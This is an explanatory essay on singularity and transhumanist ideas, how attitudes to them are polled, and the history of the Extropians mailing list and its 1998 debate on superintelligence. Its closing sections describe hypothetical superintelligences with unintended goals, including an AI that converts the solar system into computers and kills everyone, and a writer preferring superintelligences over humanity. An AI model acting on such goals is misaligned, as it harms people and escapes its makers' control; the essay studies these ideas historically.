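# Attitudes toward the singularity and transhumanism, and the online communities that first discussed superintelligence

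## What are the singularity and transhumanism, and how are attitudes to them measured?

The singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future change too fast or too strangely for people to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The two ideas have appeared together since about 1990, mainly on internet mailing lists but also in science fiction and small societies of enthusiasts. They have since spread to large AI companies and national opinion polls. Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to find out who expects machines to overtake people and who worries about it.

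### Three senses of the singularity

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) took von Neumann to mean faster ordinary progress. Later writers have used the term for different, more specific ideas.

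The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) ends its quotation of Good just before this condition, while Vinge quotes the condition and complains that Good did not follow up the danger.

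Good's argument shows that improvement can feed on itself, but not that the process will run away. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, added the condition that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers *k* others, one initial improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. This total approaches 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is above 1, the total grows until some physical limit stops it. Researchers still use "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI improves AI, with each round making the next one faster or larger. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that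 AI will probably take over the software loop first.

A hard takeoff is an abrupt rise from human-level to far superhuman AI, and a soft takeoff is a gradual one. A hard takeoff is not the same as an intelligence explosion, because an intelligence explosion could start slowly, and human engineers could in principle produce an abrupt jump without help from AI.

Vinge's 1993 essay describes the singularity as a limit on prediction, the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It lists four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, people joined very closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The argument for the limit is that anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind will do would have to be at least as clever.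 Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play as well as it does. Taken literally, the argument rules out too much, since a poor player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge also guessed at life after the singularity, by analogy with the way people treat animals. In 1998, people online disagreed about how much prediction Vinge meant to rule out.

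The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a third sense, accelerating change. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. One way to reach that figure is to count ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the pace of 2000, which gives 20,460 years. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. Both calculations treat progress as a single quantity with a measurable speed, an assumption that a sceptic would probably question first.

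In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date of about 2045 for the singularity and described it as a merger of people with AI. In his account, growth stays finite, and "singularity" is a metaphor for a change too radical for present-day minds to grasp. Because he expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt, his singularity is much less opaque than Vinge's.

In the same essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest versions of these ideas support each other but the strong versions conflict. A person can consistently believe that change is speeding up, that smarter minds would make the world stranger, and that smarter minds could build even smarter ones. But extending a smooth curve of change to 2099 means predicting a world that is unpredictable under the strong form of Vinge's thesis. An intelligence explosion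 would also break the curve, because research would then run at the speed of machines. Two people who tell a pollster that they believe in the singularity may therefore hold forecasts that cannot both come true.

### Superintelligence and transhumanism

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a computer that excels only at chess does not qualify. Vinge distinguished a "weak" kind, a human-like mind that runs faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks better. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up and left to think for a thousand years, would produce one human insight. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2016) used a lower threshold. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least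 as well as a typical human. Other surveys have used the same term with different definitions.

The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957. The anthropologist Abou Farman notes in *Transhumanism* (2022) that Huxley's essay on the subject doesn't mention machines. Huxley recommended "techniques of spiritual development". The modern meaning comes from the philosopher Max More, whose followers in California, the extropians, combined transhumanism with optimism and libertarian politics from around 1990. Transhumanists have long been interested in cryonics, which means preserving the dead at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Many also hope for mind uploading, or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Bostrom describes uploading as scanning the brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons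 from the scan, and then running a model of the whole brain on a powerful computer.

Insiders and observers disagree about what is central to transhumanism. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, says its aim is to make enhancements safely available to everyone, and that it does not depend on superintelligence or uploading. Memory drugs, genetic tests on embryos and better prosthetics would be enough for now. Farman, a critic, sees its core as the theory that the mind is information, so a computer can hold it and biological humans will eventually be obsolete. Each description fits some transhumanists, but a survey about gene editing or brain implants measures attitudes relevant to Bostrom's version and provides almost no evidence about attitudes to Farman's.

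A person can therefore accept one of these ideas and reject the rest. Bostrom reports that some transhumanists think a singularity is likely, while others expect that AI will never bring very sudden change. Transhumanists also disagree about whether an uploaded copy would be the same person. Someone may be sure that superintelligence is coming but not want the human body altered. A biologist could expect superhuman people without superhuman computers, since improving human intelligence through biology is one of Vinge's four routes. The label "singularitarian" also has two meanings. Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. More commonly, it means someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should work to bring it about or make it go well. Yudkowsky was a singularitarian in this second sense, and he coined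 the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence designed to remain good for humanity.

### Expecting, wanting and fearing

The founding texts show that expecting the singularity is different from wanting it, and that a person can both want and fear it. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine and wanted one. He wrote in the first sentence of his paper, in the extracts on organism.earth, that human survival depends on building it early. Vinge expected much the same but was uneasy. He argued that no government could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings too great an advantage over competitors, and that the results could be "pretty bad", including human extinction. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity but admits he is not entirely comfortable with all its consequences.

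Polls often fail to separate these attitudes. If few people say they are worried about superintelligence, the rest may think it is safe or that it will never exist. "Do you believe in the singularity?" is a worse question, because both enthusiasts and people who dread it could answer yes.

Müller and Bostrom asked about each attitude separately. One question asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, with "never" as an option. Another asked how likely machines were to surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years, of HLMI. A third asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The questions on speed and outcome told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, so even a firm sceptic could answer them. However, the answers can be mistaken for overall probabilities.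 Someone who gives HLMI a 20% chance of ever arriving, and a bad outcome a 30% chance if it does, puts the overall chance of a bad outcome from HLMI at 6%. Reporting 30% as that person's overall estimate would overstate it by a factor of five.

### Who answers

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a population. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires that each person have a "known non-zero probability" of selection from a known list, such as a list of postal addresses. Because selection is random, the pollster can use probability theory to calculate the likely size of the sampling error.

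Take a random sample of 2,000 adults and a yes-or-no question. If a share *p* of the population would say yes, the result varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, so pollsters usually quote that worst case. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. The margin of error is therefore

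1.96 × √(0.25/2000) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points either way. If 50% of such a sample says yes, the true figure probably lies between 47.8% and 52.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a subgroup of 500 within the sample has a margin of about 4.4 points. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call this "wiggle room".

The margin of error covers only the chance differences between one random sample and another. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to report a "total margin of error" that also includes other sources of error, such as refusals, which affect random samples too. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* gives the example of a poll with a margin of 3 points and an upward bias of 10 points, which will usually come out 7 to 13 points too high.

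In a self-selected sample, respondents chose to take part, so their answers may not represent any wider group. The margin-of-error formula does not apply, because it assumes that respondents were picked at random. People interested in the singularity are more likely to respond, and their interest is probably related to their opinions about it. Suppose 10% of a country's people welcome the singularity and are five times as likely as everyone else to answer a web poll about it. They will make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, of the answers. The formula gives a margin of about 2 points around 36% with 2,000 answers and about 0.2 points with 200,000, so a larger sample makes the estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to the true 10%.

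Something like this happened with a survey about COVID-19 vaccines. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook in 2021. By May, it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. In a statement published by Jesus College, Oxford, the team rated those responses no more reliable than a random sample of ten people, for which the formula gives a margin of error of roughly 31 points.

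AAPOR lets pollsters report a measure of precision for a non-probability sample only if they define the measure and describe the model behind it in detail. Some pollsters report a "credibility interval" instead of a margin of error, and AAPOR warned in 2012 that the two are not the same.

Some opt-in surveys are still useful. Companies recruit large panels of volunteers and weight the answers to match the population. According to Pew Research Center (2018), careful work of this kind gives results close to those of probability polls on presidential approval. Pew was much less sure about attitudes to science and technology, which include attitudes to the singularity and transhumanism. Dutwin (2025) finds that opt-in estimates are often sound for the whole country but less reliable for particular groups, though Dutwin helps to run a rival panel that recruits by random selection. A newer concern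 is that chatbots may fill in questionnaires. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A survey company paid for the study and has not let outsiders test its detector.

Surveys of experts have a different weakness. Researchers choose whom to invite, and most invitees may not reply. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and response rates varied widely.

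| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of all invited | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% |
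| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% | 100% |

People who attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence were a fifth of those invited but supplied more than two fifths of the answers. The survey described them as committed to the view that the field should return to that goal, so any figure for "all experts" is weighted toward their views. Nonresponse also creates wide uncertainty within a single group. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 29 replied. If 15 of them had said yes to some question, the number who would say yes among all 100 could be anything from 15 to 86, and only an assumption about the 71 who did not reply could narrow that range.

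Anthropologists study these attitudes through fieldwork, spending months or years among a group, watching what its members do and asking them what they mean. Fieldwork can answer questions that counting responses cannot, such as whether two people mean different things by "immortality", but it cannot show what percentage of a country agrees with either of them. Farman counts only a handful of sustained studies of transhumanists, including work among Mormons in the United States and among Russians who disagree with each other about how mind relates to body.

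### What the question says

Forecasts of "human-level AI" depend on how the term is defined. In an earlier survey, 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence estimated when machines would have a 50% chance of passing each of three tests, any of which the term could have meant. They gave 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing as human in conversation and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

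Labels also matter because respondents can infer from them who is asking. Müller and Bostrom kept "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence" out of their definition because they thought existing terms would tie the questionnaire to certain groups or opinions. A researcher who thought the singularity was a cult might have ignored the email, and an enthusiast might have answered out of loyalty. Müller and Bostrom instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it by what a machine can do. But one expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most human professions" was also ambiguous, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do, and a machine might manage one long before the other.

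AAPOR requires pollsters to publish the exact wording of each question, along with anything presented beforehand that might have influenced the answers. Wording matters here because a neutral term like HLMI makes sceptics more likely to reply, but it also changes what they are asked. Their answers are about machines that can do people's jobs, not about whether such machines would bring on a singularity.

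## Who discussed the singularity online in the 1990s?

Superintelligence was a minor topic in universities when Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012. In the 1990s it was almost absent from them, and most of the people who discussed it at length did so by email in their spare time. They met mainly on the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991 and drew on several older interests.

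Robert Ettinger launched cryonics with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962). According to Bostrom, two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let the bodies in their care thaw, and the practice came to look like a macabre scam. Other groups formed around life extension and space colonies. In 1986 Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, about machines that would build things molecule by molecule (nanotechnology), and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to prepare the world for them. Cryonicists had reason to be interested in such machines, which might one day repair cells damaged by freezing. But Bostrom writes that in the 1970s and 1980s these groups were often isolated from one another and had no common worldview.

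Max More and Tom Bell, two students at the University of Southern California, helped to bring them together. More had grown up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied at Oxford. In 1988 he and Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they used for the opposite of entropy. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) puts the first print run at 50 copies. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute held its first conference in 1994 in Sunnyvale, California, where the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote speech on how robots would inevitably supersede people, according to Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). The group was still small. The institute's headquarters was an upstairs room in More's apartment, and McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story for the *Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up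 members and another 500 people who read the list.

Enthusiasts also used Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion boards called newsgroups. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024) write in *Cosmos-Politanism* that young academics, lone enthusiasts and transhumanist organisations in America and Europe found one another through newsgroups and mailing lists. At least some Extropians preferred email. When members of the Cypherpunks mailing list, which covered cryptography and privacy, considered switching to a newsgroup, Harry Hawk (1993) urged them not to in *Future of the list* and offered them the Extropians' software.

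### How the list worked

A mailing list sends every message to every subscriber, so a busy one can be unreadable. Ray Cromwell (1994), in *mailing list software*, put the list's traffic at about 50 messages a day. He had written the software under contract to the institute. Subscribers could block a person or a topic, and each night the program sent them a list of what it had held back. Some people blocked everything and used the nightly list to request the threads that interested them. Subscribers could also search recent messages or receive them in batches.

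Traffic on the Extropians list varied a good deal. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, which James Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks, shows only 24 messages from 21 people around the end of May 1994, or about three a day.

Cromwell's figure looks typical over the longer run. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a website for browsing the archive, reports about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years, or roughly 45 messages a day and 65 per author. After technical trouble, the list moved to a new platform under a slightly different name. The two lists together contain 256,000 messages over 20 years.

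These totals leave out the list's first five years because the public archive begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. Subscribers kept earlier messages on their own computers. Robin Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, suggested that one volunteer collect them, ask the writers for permission to publish, and run a program to delete everything by anyone who had not agreed, including quotations. Claims about who first raised an idea on the list are therefore hardest to check for its earliest years.

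Superintelligence was one of many subjects on the mailing list. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, Hal Finney (1996) recalled joining in August 1991 and posting first about a book called *The Big Bang Never Happened*. In *META: Ye Olde Liste*, a subscriber who signed as The Low Willow (1996) remembered an exchange of recipes, probably for people eating very little in the hope of living longer, and thought it more practical than most other threads. Even in the official creed, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) was cautious about the singularity, describing it as something that technological progress was leading to "in the eyes of some of us".

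By the end of 1996, Yudkowsky, then 17, was a determined advocate of reaching the singularity as soon as possible. In *Interim purpose* (1996), he forwarded to the list a private exchange with Tim Freeman, who had read his web pages and disagreed that this should be the goal.

### Who wrote there

Bostrom names Finney, Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Alexander Chislenko among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. Finney was a programmer interested in cryptography, Hanson was training as an economist, and Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Wei Dai, another cryptography enthusiast, also took part and now hosts an index of the old messages. Bostrom posted occasionally while a student in London. Some people mainly read the list. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalls the novelist Charles Stross saying that the ideas in *Accelerando*, a novel about the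 singularity, came from years of reading it.

Online lists of "notable members" include some doubtful names. Wikipedia's list, which the introduction to the archive website repeats, includes Julian Assange, Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil. Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, certainly wrote there. In an archived message, Assange (2000) asked whether anyone ran a filtered version without the paranoiacs and Area 51 devotees.

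More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, records that Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the keynote speech in 1995 and that Drexler spoke at the 1994 conference. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls both of them prominent members. They may have posted to the society's mailing list, but their talks don't show that they did. The evidence that Kurzweil posted is weaker still, since neither Bostrom's list of regulars nor More's comment mentions him. A signed message in the archive would settle whether any of the three posted.

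### Why amateurs had the subject to themselves

AI researchers had made embarrassing predictions before. In the 1960s several leading figures expected machines to match people within a generation. Funding fell in the 1970s when progress disappointed. It fell again in the late 1980s after the collapse of the market for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In the 1990s most of the field worked on narrower problems where it could measure success, such as speech recognition, planning and learning from data. This approach had a major success in 1997, when Deep Blue, a machine that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

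A young academic probably had little to gain from writing about superintelligence then. Few journals or funders would have wanted the work, and it would have associated the writer with people who planned to have their heads frozen. Senior researchers could take that risk. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the Extropy Institute's board, and Minsky was willing to address its members. McClellan also heard scientists "batting around the same ideas" in respectable American laboratories. So professionals did discuss the subject, but few argued about it publicly at length.

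Nobody needed credentials or a referee's approval to post on the list. Bostrom says that the quality of transhumanist email discussions varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best of them were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. He took part, so he is probably somewhat fond of them, but his judgement is still plausible because there was so little in print to compare them with.

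### Three ideas of the future

People on the list agreed that humans could become something greater, but disagreed about what would bring this about. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s. She found three conceptions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and connects them with different liberal ideas of what drives history: individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves, markets that organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. The Extropians and their successors can illustrate all three conceptions.

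Romana Machado, an Apple employee whom McClellan interviewed, is a good example of a Promethean. She had published a plan for fighting entropy in one's own life that didn't depend on anyone else's actions. Its five points were to care for your mind, care for your body, plan your finances, learn to defend yourself and sign a cryonics contract.

Hanson's proposal for an "ideas futures" market fits the spontaneous conception. People would bet on disputed scientific questions, and the price would combine what they knew. If a contract that pays $1 when a machine passes a test by a certain date sells for 20 cents, the price implies a chance of about 20%, without a committee deciding whose opinion counts. More's principles rest on the same idea, that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather.

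Bostrom's later work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, is the clearest example of the scalar conception. If the welfare of every future person counts, and there could be an enormous number of them, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. Bell and Taillandier describe his idea of a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, possibly a superintelligence, that could solve problems of global coordination. Anyone who trusts spontaneous order has reason to dread a singleton, and some libertarian transhumanists have attacked the idea as "AI vanguardism".

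### Politics and the World Transhumanist Association

The list's participants were mostly young, male and libertarian. Hughes reports a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80% of respondents were men, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but other descriptions of the list are similar. Some women said they left because of an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. Hughes is a sociologist on the political left who became secretary of a rival organisation, so he had reasons to emphasise the list's faults.

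The institute's politics were radical. More's principles listed democracy with tribalism and feudalism among the systems that humanity was "evolving away from". He told McClellan that the oceans and the air should have private owners, who would make polluters pay. Tom Bell proposed a stateless society in international waters. The theory of spontaneous order also drew some dissent. Finney pointed out that in one sense everything that happens is spontaneous, so governments could count as examples of it. In 2000 More replaced "Spontaneous Order" in the principles with "Open Society" and wrote that extropian ideas were compatible with several kinds of liberal society.

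Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, though Hughes dates Bostrom's first efforts to 1997. It was open to all political views, which gave people who liked transhumanism but not the extropians' libertarianism an alternative. The founders also hoped to make transhumanism academically respectable and free it from what critics saw as cultishness. The break was only partial, since More and other leading extropians helped draft the association's founding documents.

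The association's declaration said that it would be tragic if intelligent life became extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. According to Hughes, the Extropians generally dismissed such dangers. The association had about 1,500 basic members in 2002 and, by Bostrom's count, about 3,000 in more than 100 countries by 2005.

Meanwhile the Extropians argued about their own list. In December 1997 some subscribers wanted a separate one for paying members. Hawk (1997), who had once managed the list, replied in *Re: New option* that hiring a few PhDs to screen every post would also improve it, if subscribers would pay for them. In a November 2000 message preserved as *Approval Procedure*, More defended a temporary rule requiring people who had not joined the institute to give their real name and a telephone number. He complained that two or three people were "wildly overreacting".

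### Disputes over race

In 2000 Hughes discovered that a site full of neo-Nazi propaganda had joined a "webring", a chain of linked transhumanist websites. The site's owner wanted a state that would use coercion to breed a superior species. Most participants on the webring's mailing list abhorred the Nazism, but they disagreed about whether it could count as transhumanist and whether to expel the site. The webring's organiser refused to expel it and shut down the ring instead. A replacement ring banned racist sites. In early 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. The association's FAQ, which Bostrom had largely written, already called racism unacceptable.

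A message Bostrom wrote to the Extropians list in the mid-1990s caused a scandal two decades later. In a thread about offensive styles of communication, he wrote that he believed it was true that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and he used a racial slur, as The Daily Beast reported in *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* (2023). He published the message himself on 9 January 2023 because he had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material.

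In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), Bostrom called the message disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and said he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. He described unequal access to education, nutrition and health care as a cause of differences in cognitive capacity. He said he was no expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups and would leave that question to others.

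Bostrom's apology did not satisfy everyone. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023) connected the email with older criticism of his writing on "dysgenic pressures", the worry that a population's intelligence could fall if less able people had more children. The University of Oxford investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

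## What did the early forums argue about superintelligence?

The Extropians' most organised argument about superintelligence took place in September 1998, when Hanson tried to focus the list on one text, Vinge's 1993 essay. Conversations about the singularity usually ranged so widely that nobody examined any claim for long. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that Hanson invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join in on the list for two weeks. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were among those who sent nothing, so the participants were mostly list regulars and a few science-fiction writers.

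### Could people understand a superhuman mind?

Finney questioned a popular comparison, that a posthuman will be to a person as a person is to an insect. Because insects understand nothing about people, the comparison seems to show that people could understand nothing about posthumans. But insects probably don't understand anything at all, Finney wrote, so the fair test is whether they predict people as well as they predict the rest of their world. Many insects pass this test. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which helps it escape people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have benefited from living with people. People might therefore predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything else.

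A weakness in the argument is that butterflies flee because, over millions of years, the ones that didn't left fewer descendants, and people would have no such history with posthumans. Insects also do badly when people try something new, such as draining a marsh.

Hanson also disputed Vinge's comparison of people beside posthumans to goldfish. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can, he thought somebody could explain a cleverer mind to them in general terms, even if only slowly. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer. He still suspected posthumans would be unknowable, but for the sake of argument he claimed only that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it.

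### How fast would things change?

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to the idea that our descendants might become unimaginable, but he considered timing the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that this might happen over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

Vinge argued by analogy with natural selection, which can test a design only by trying it out in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, which Vinge estimated solves many problems thousands of times faster, and he expected computers to run such tests faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. He objected that the growth rate rose greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. He added that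 computers then became enormously faster, but the growth rate hardly changed.

As Finney replied, the first fact shows only that other things also affect growth. The second is harder to answer, but Finney suggested that computers still supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. If computing power kept growing, it would overtake human brainpower within a few decades. If programs then used that power as well as people use their brains, the world's ability to solve problems might grow a millionfold or more.

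Hanson asked what would follow if Finney were right. If computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their usual rate, the economy would double about every two years. Its yearly growth would be

√2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, or about 41%.

The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. At Hanson's rate it would be 32 times as large after a decade, compared with about 1.3 times at the present rate.

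Even so, Hanson wasn't sure that this was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubles every two years grows by about 3% in a month, as much as the real economy grows in a year. But in his essay, Vinge imagined the human era ending a month or two after machines woke up, or even a day or two. For that to happen, the doubling time would have to shrink as well.

Yudkowsky had described a way for it to shrink in an essay on his website. Suppose that computers as clever as people do the research that makes computers faster, and that each doubling of speed takes two years of thinking. The first doubling takes two years. The computers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

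2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years the speed is, on paper, infinite.

Hanson didn't believe that hardware progress sped up in proportion to the thinking put into it. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved, and he doubted that twice as many chip researchers would halve the doubling time. He had argued in his written comment that computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades, while their design tasks became harder.

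The outcome depends on how much harder each doubling of computer speed is than the last. Suppose each doubling needs *d* times as much thinking as the one before. Because the thinking also runs twice as fast, each doubling takes *d*/2 times as long as the last. If *d* is 1, this is Yudkowsky's sum. If *d* is 1.5, the doublings take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 years in total, so speed still reaches infinity, but later. If *d* is 2, the harder work exactly cancels the faster thinking, and computers keep doubling in speed every two years. If *d* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Hanson asked whether anyone on the list had figures for the number of people in chip research, which would have been a start on estimating *d*.

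Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, pointed out that the loop was already running, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He saw no reason for it to become explosive when it had so far been exponential.

Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19, replied that his sum was an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument. His actual forecast was bolder. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman AI within five years, and that the singularity would come between an hour and a year later. The main support he offered was his own belief that he could do it, which nobody else could check.

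### Vinge's list

Vinge joined in on 16 September and reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring kinds of progress that people would find less understandable than earlier kinds. He then ranked some scenarios, while calling it foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff in networks of many small processors.
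2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a global organism.

His two favourites were therefore the most abrupt change on offer and no singularity at all.

Vinge had explained the second in his earlier reply to the written comments. He made up a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Ten doublings of hardware, about a thousandfold improvement, would add just ten equal steps to what software can do. He didn't claim that the law was true, but he gave two signs to look for. If programmers kept to strictly deterministic engineering, he would bet on the failure. If they began to get good performance from big systems by unpredictable,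 biological methods, the singularity was probably coming. Engineers now train neural networks on data instead of writing out their rules, which is quite close to Vinge's second sign. This is evidence against his no-singularity scenario, but it is little help in judging whether a takeoff would be hard or soft.

Hanson gave up the same day. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept backed by analysis, but now concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about dates and speeds were separate and undefended. This is a little harsh, since the signs about software were testable. But Hanson was right about the two core claims. They specify no rate of change, so hardly anything that happened in the years after the first superhuman AI could prove them wrong.

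Yudkowsky thought the exercise was misconceived. In a message Hanson quoted on 11 September, he called Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to debate until someone supplied a specific model with assumptions to challenge. Yudkowsky also objected to treating the singularity as Vinge's property, since Vinge had noticed it, not invented it. Ten years later, he and Hanson argued about more specific models.

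### From haste to Friendly AI

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians and called haste the interim meaning of life. He explained why in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion. He argued that people don't know what is ultimately good, and that a superintelligence would be better at working it out and bringing it about, so the best thing people can do is build one. If he had to choose between humanity and the superintelligences, he would side with the latter. He also thought it a terrible idea to give an AI arbitrary goals, because an AI told to serve humans might end up with a different meaning for "serve" or "humans".

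In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still certain that the "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, but no longer certain that they wouldn't take people apart for spare atoms. He added that his dedication to the singularity would barely change if the odds moved anywhere between 0% and 90%.

The argument for haste assumes that some things really are good, that a cleverer mind is more likely to discover them, and that a mind that discovers them will act on that knowledge. The last assumption is the shakiest, and Bostrom rejected it in the same 1998 discussion. He wrote that a superintelligence would keep the basic values its makers gave it, and that it was a mistake to think it would "revolt" in favour of something worthier. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible,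 but he couldn't imagine why anybody would choose to build it. He thought a superintelligence could end up with values its makers hadn't intended only if they made a serious mistake.

By June 2001 Yudkowsky was trying to prevent that mistake. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to design a Friendly AI. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would fail as the AI improved. He also wanted the AI to act well even if its programmers were wrong about what that meant.

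In one of his examples, an AI sets out to solve a mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and converts the solar system into computers, killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who hears this story knows at once that the AI has behaved badly. If an AI fully understood that judgement, its designers might not need to compromise. But an AI could understand it perfectly and still not care about it.

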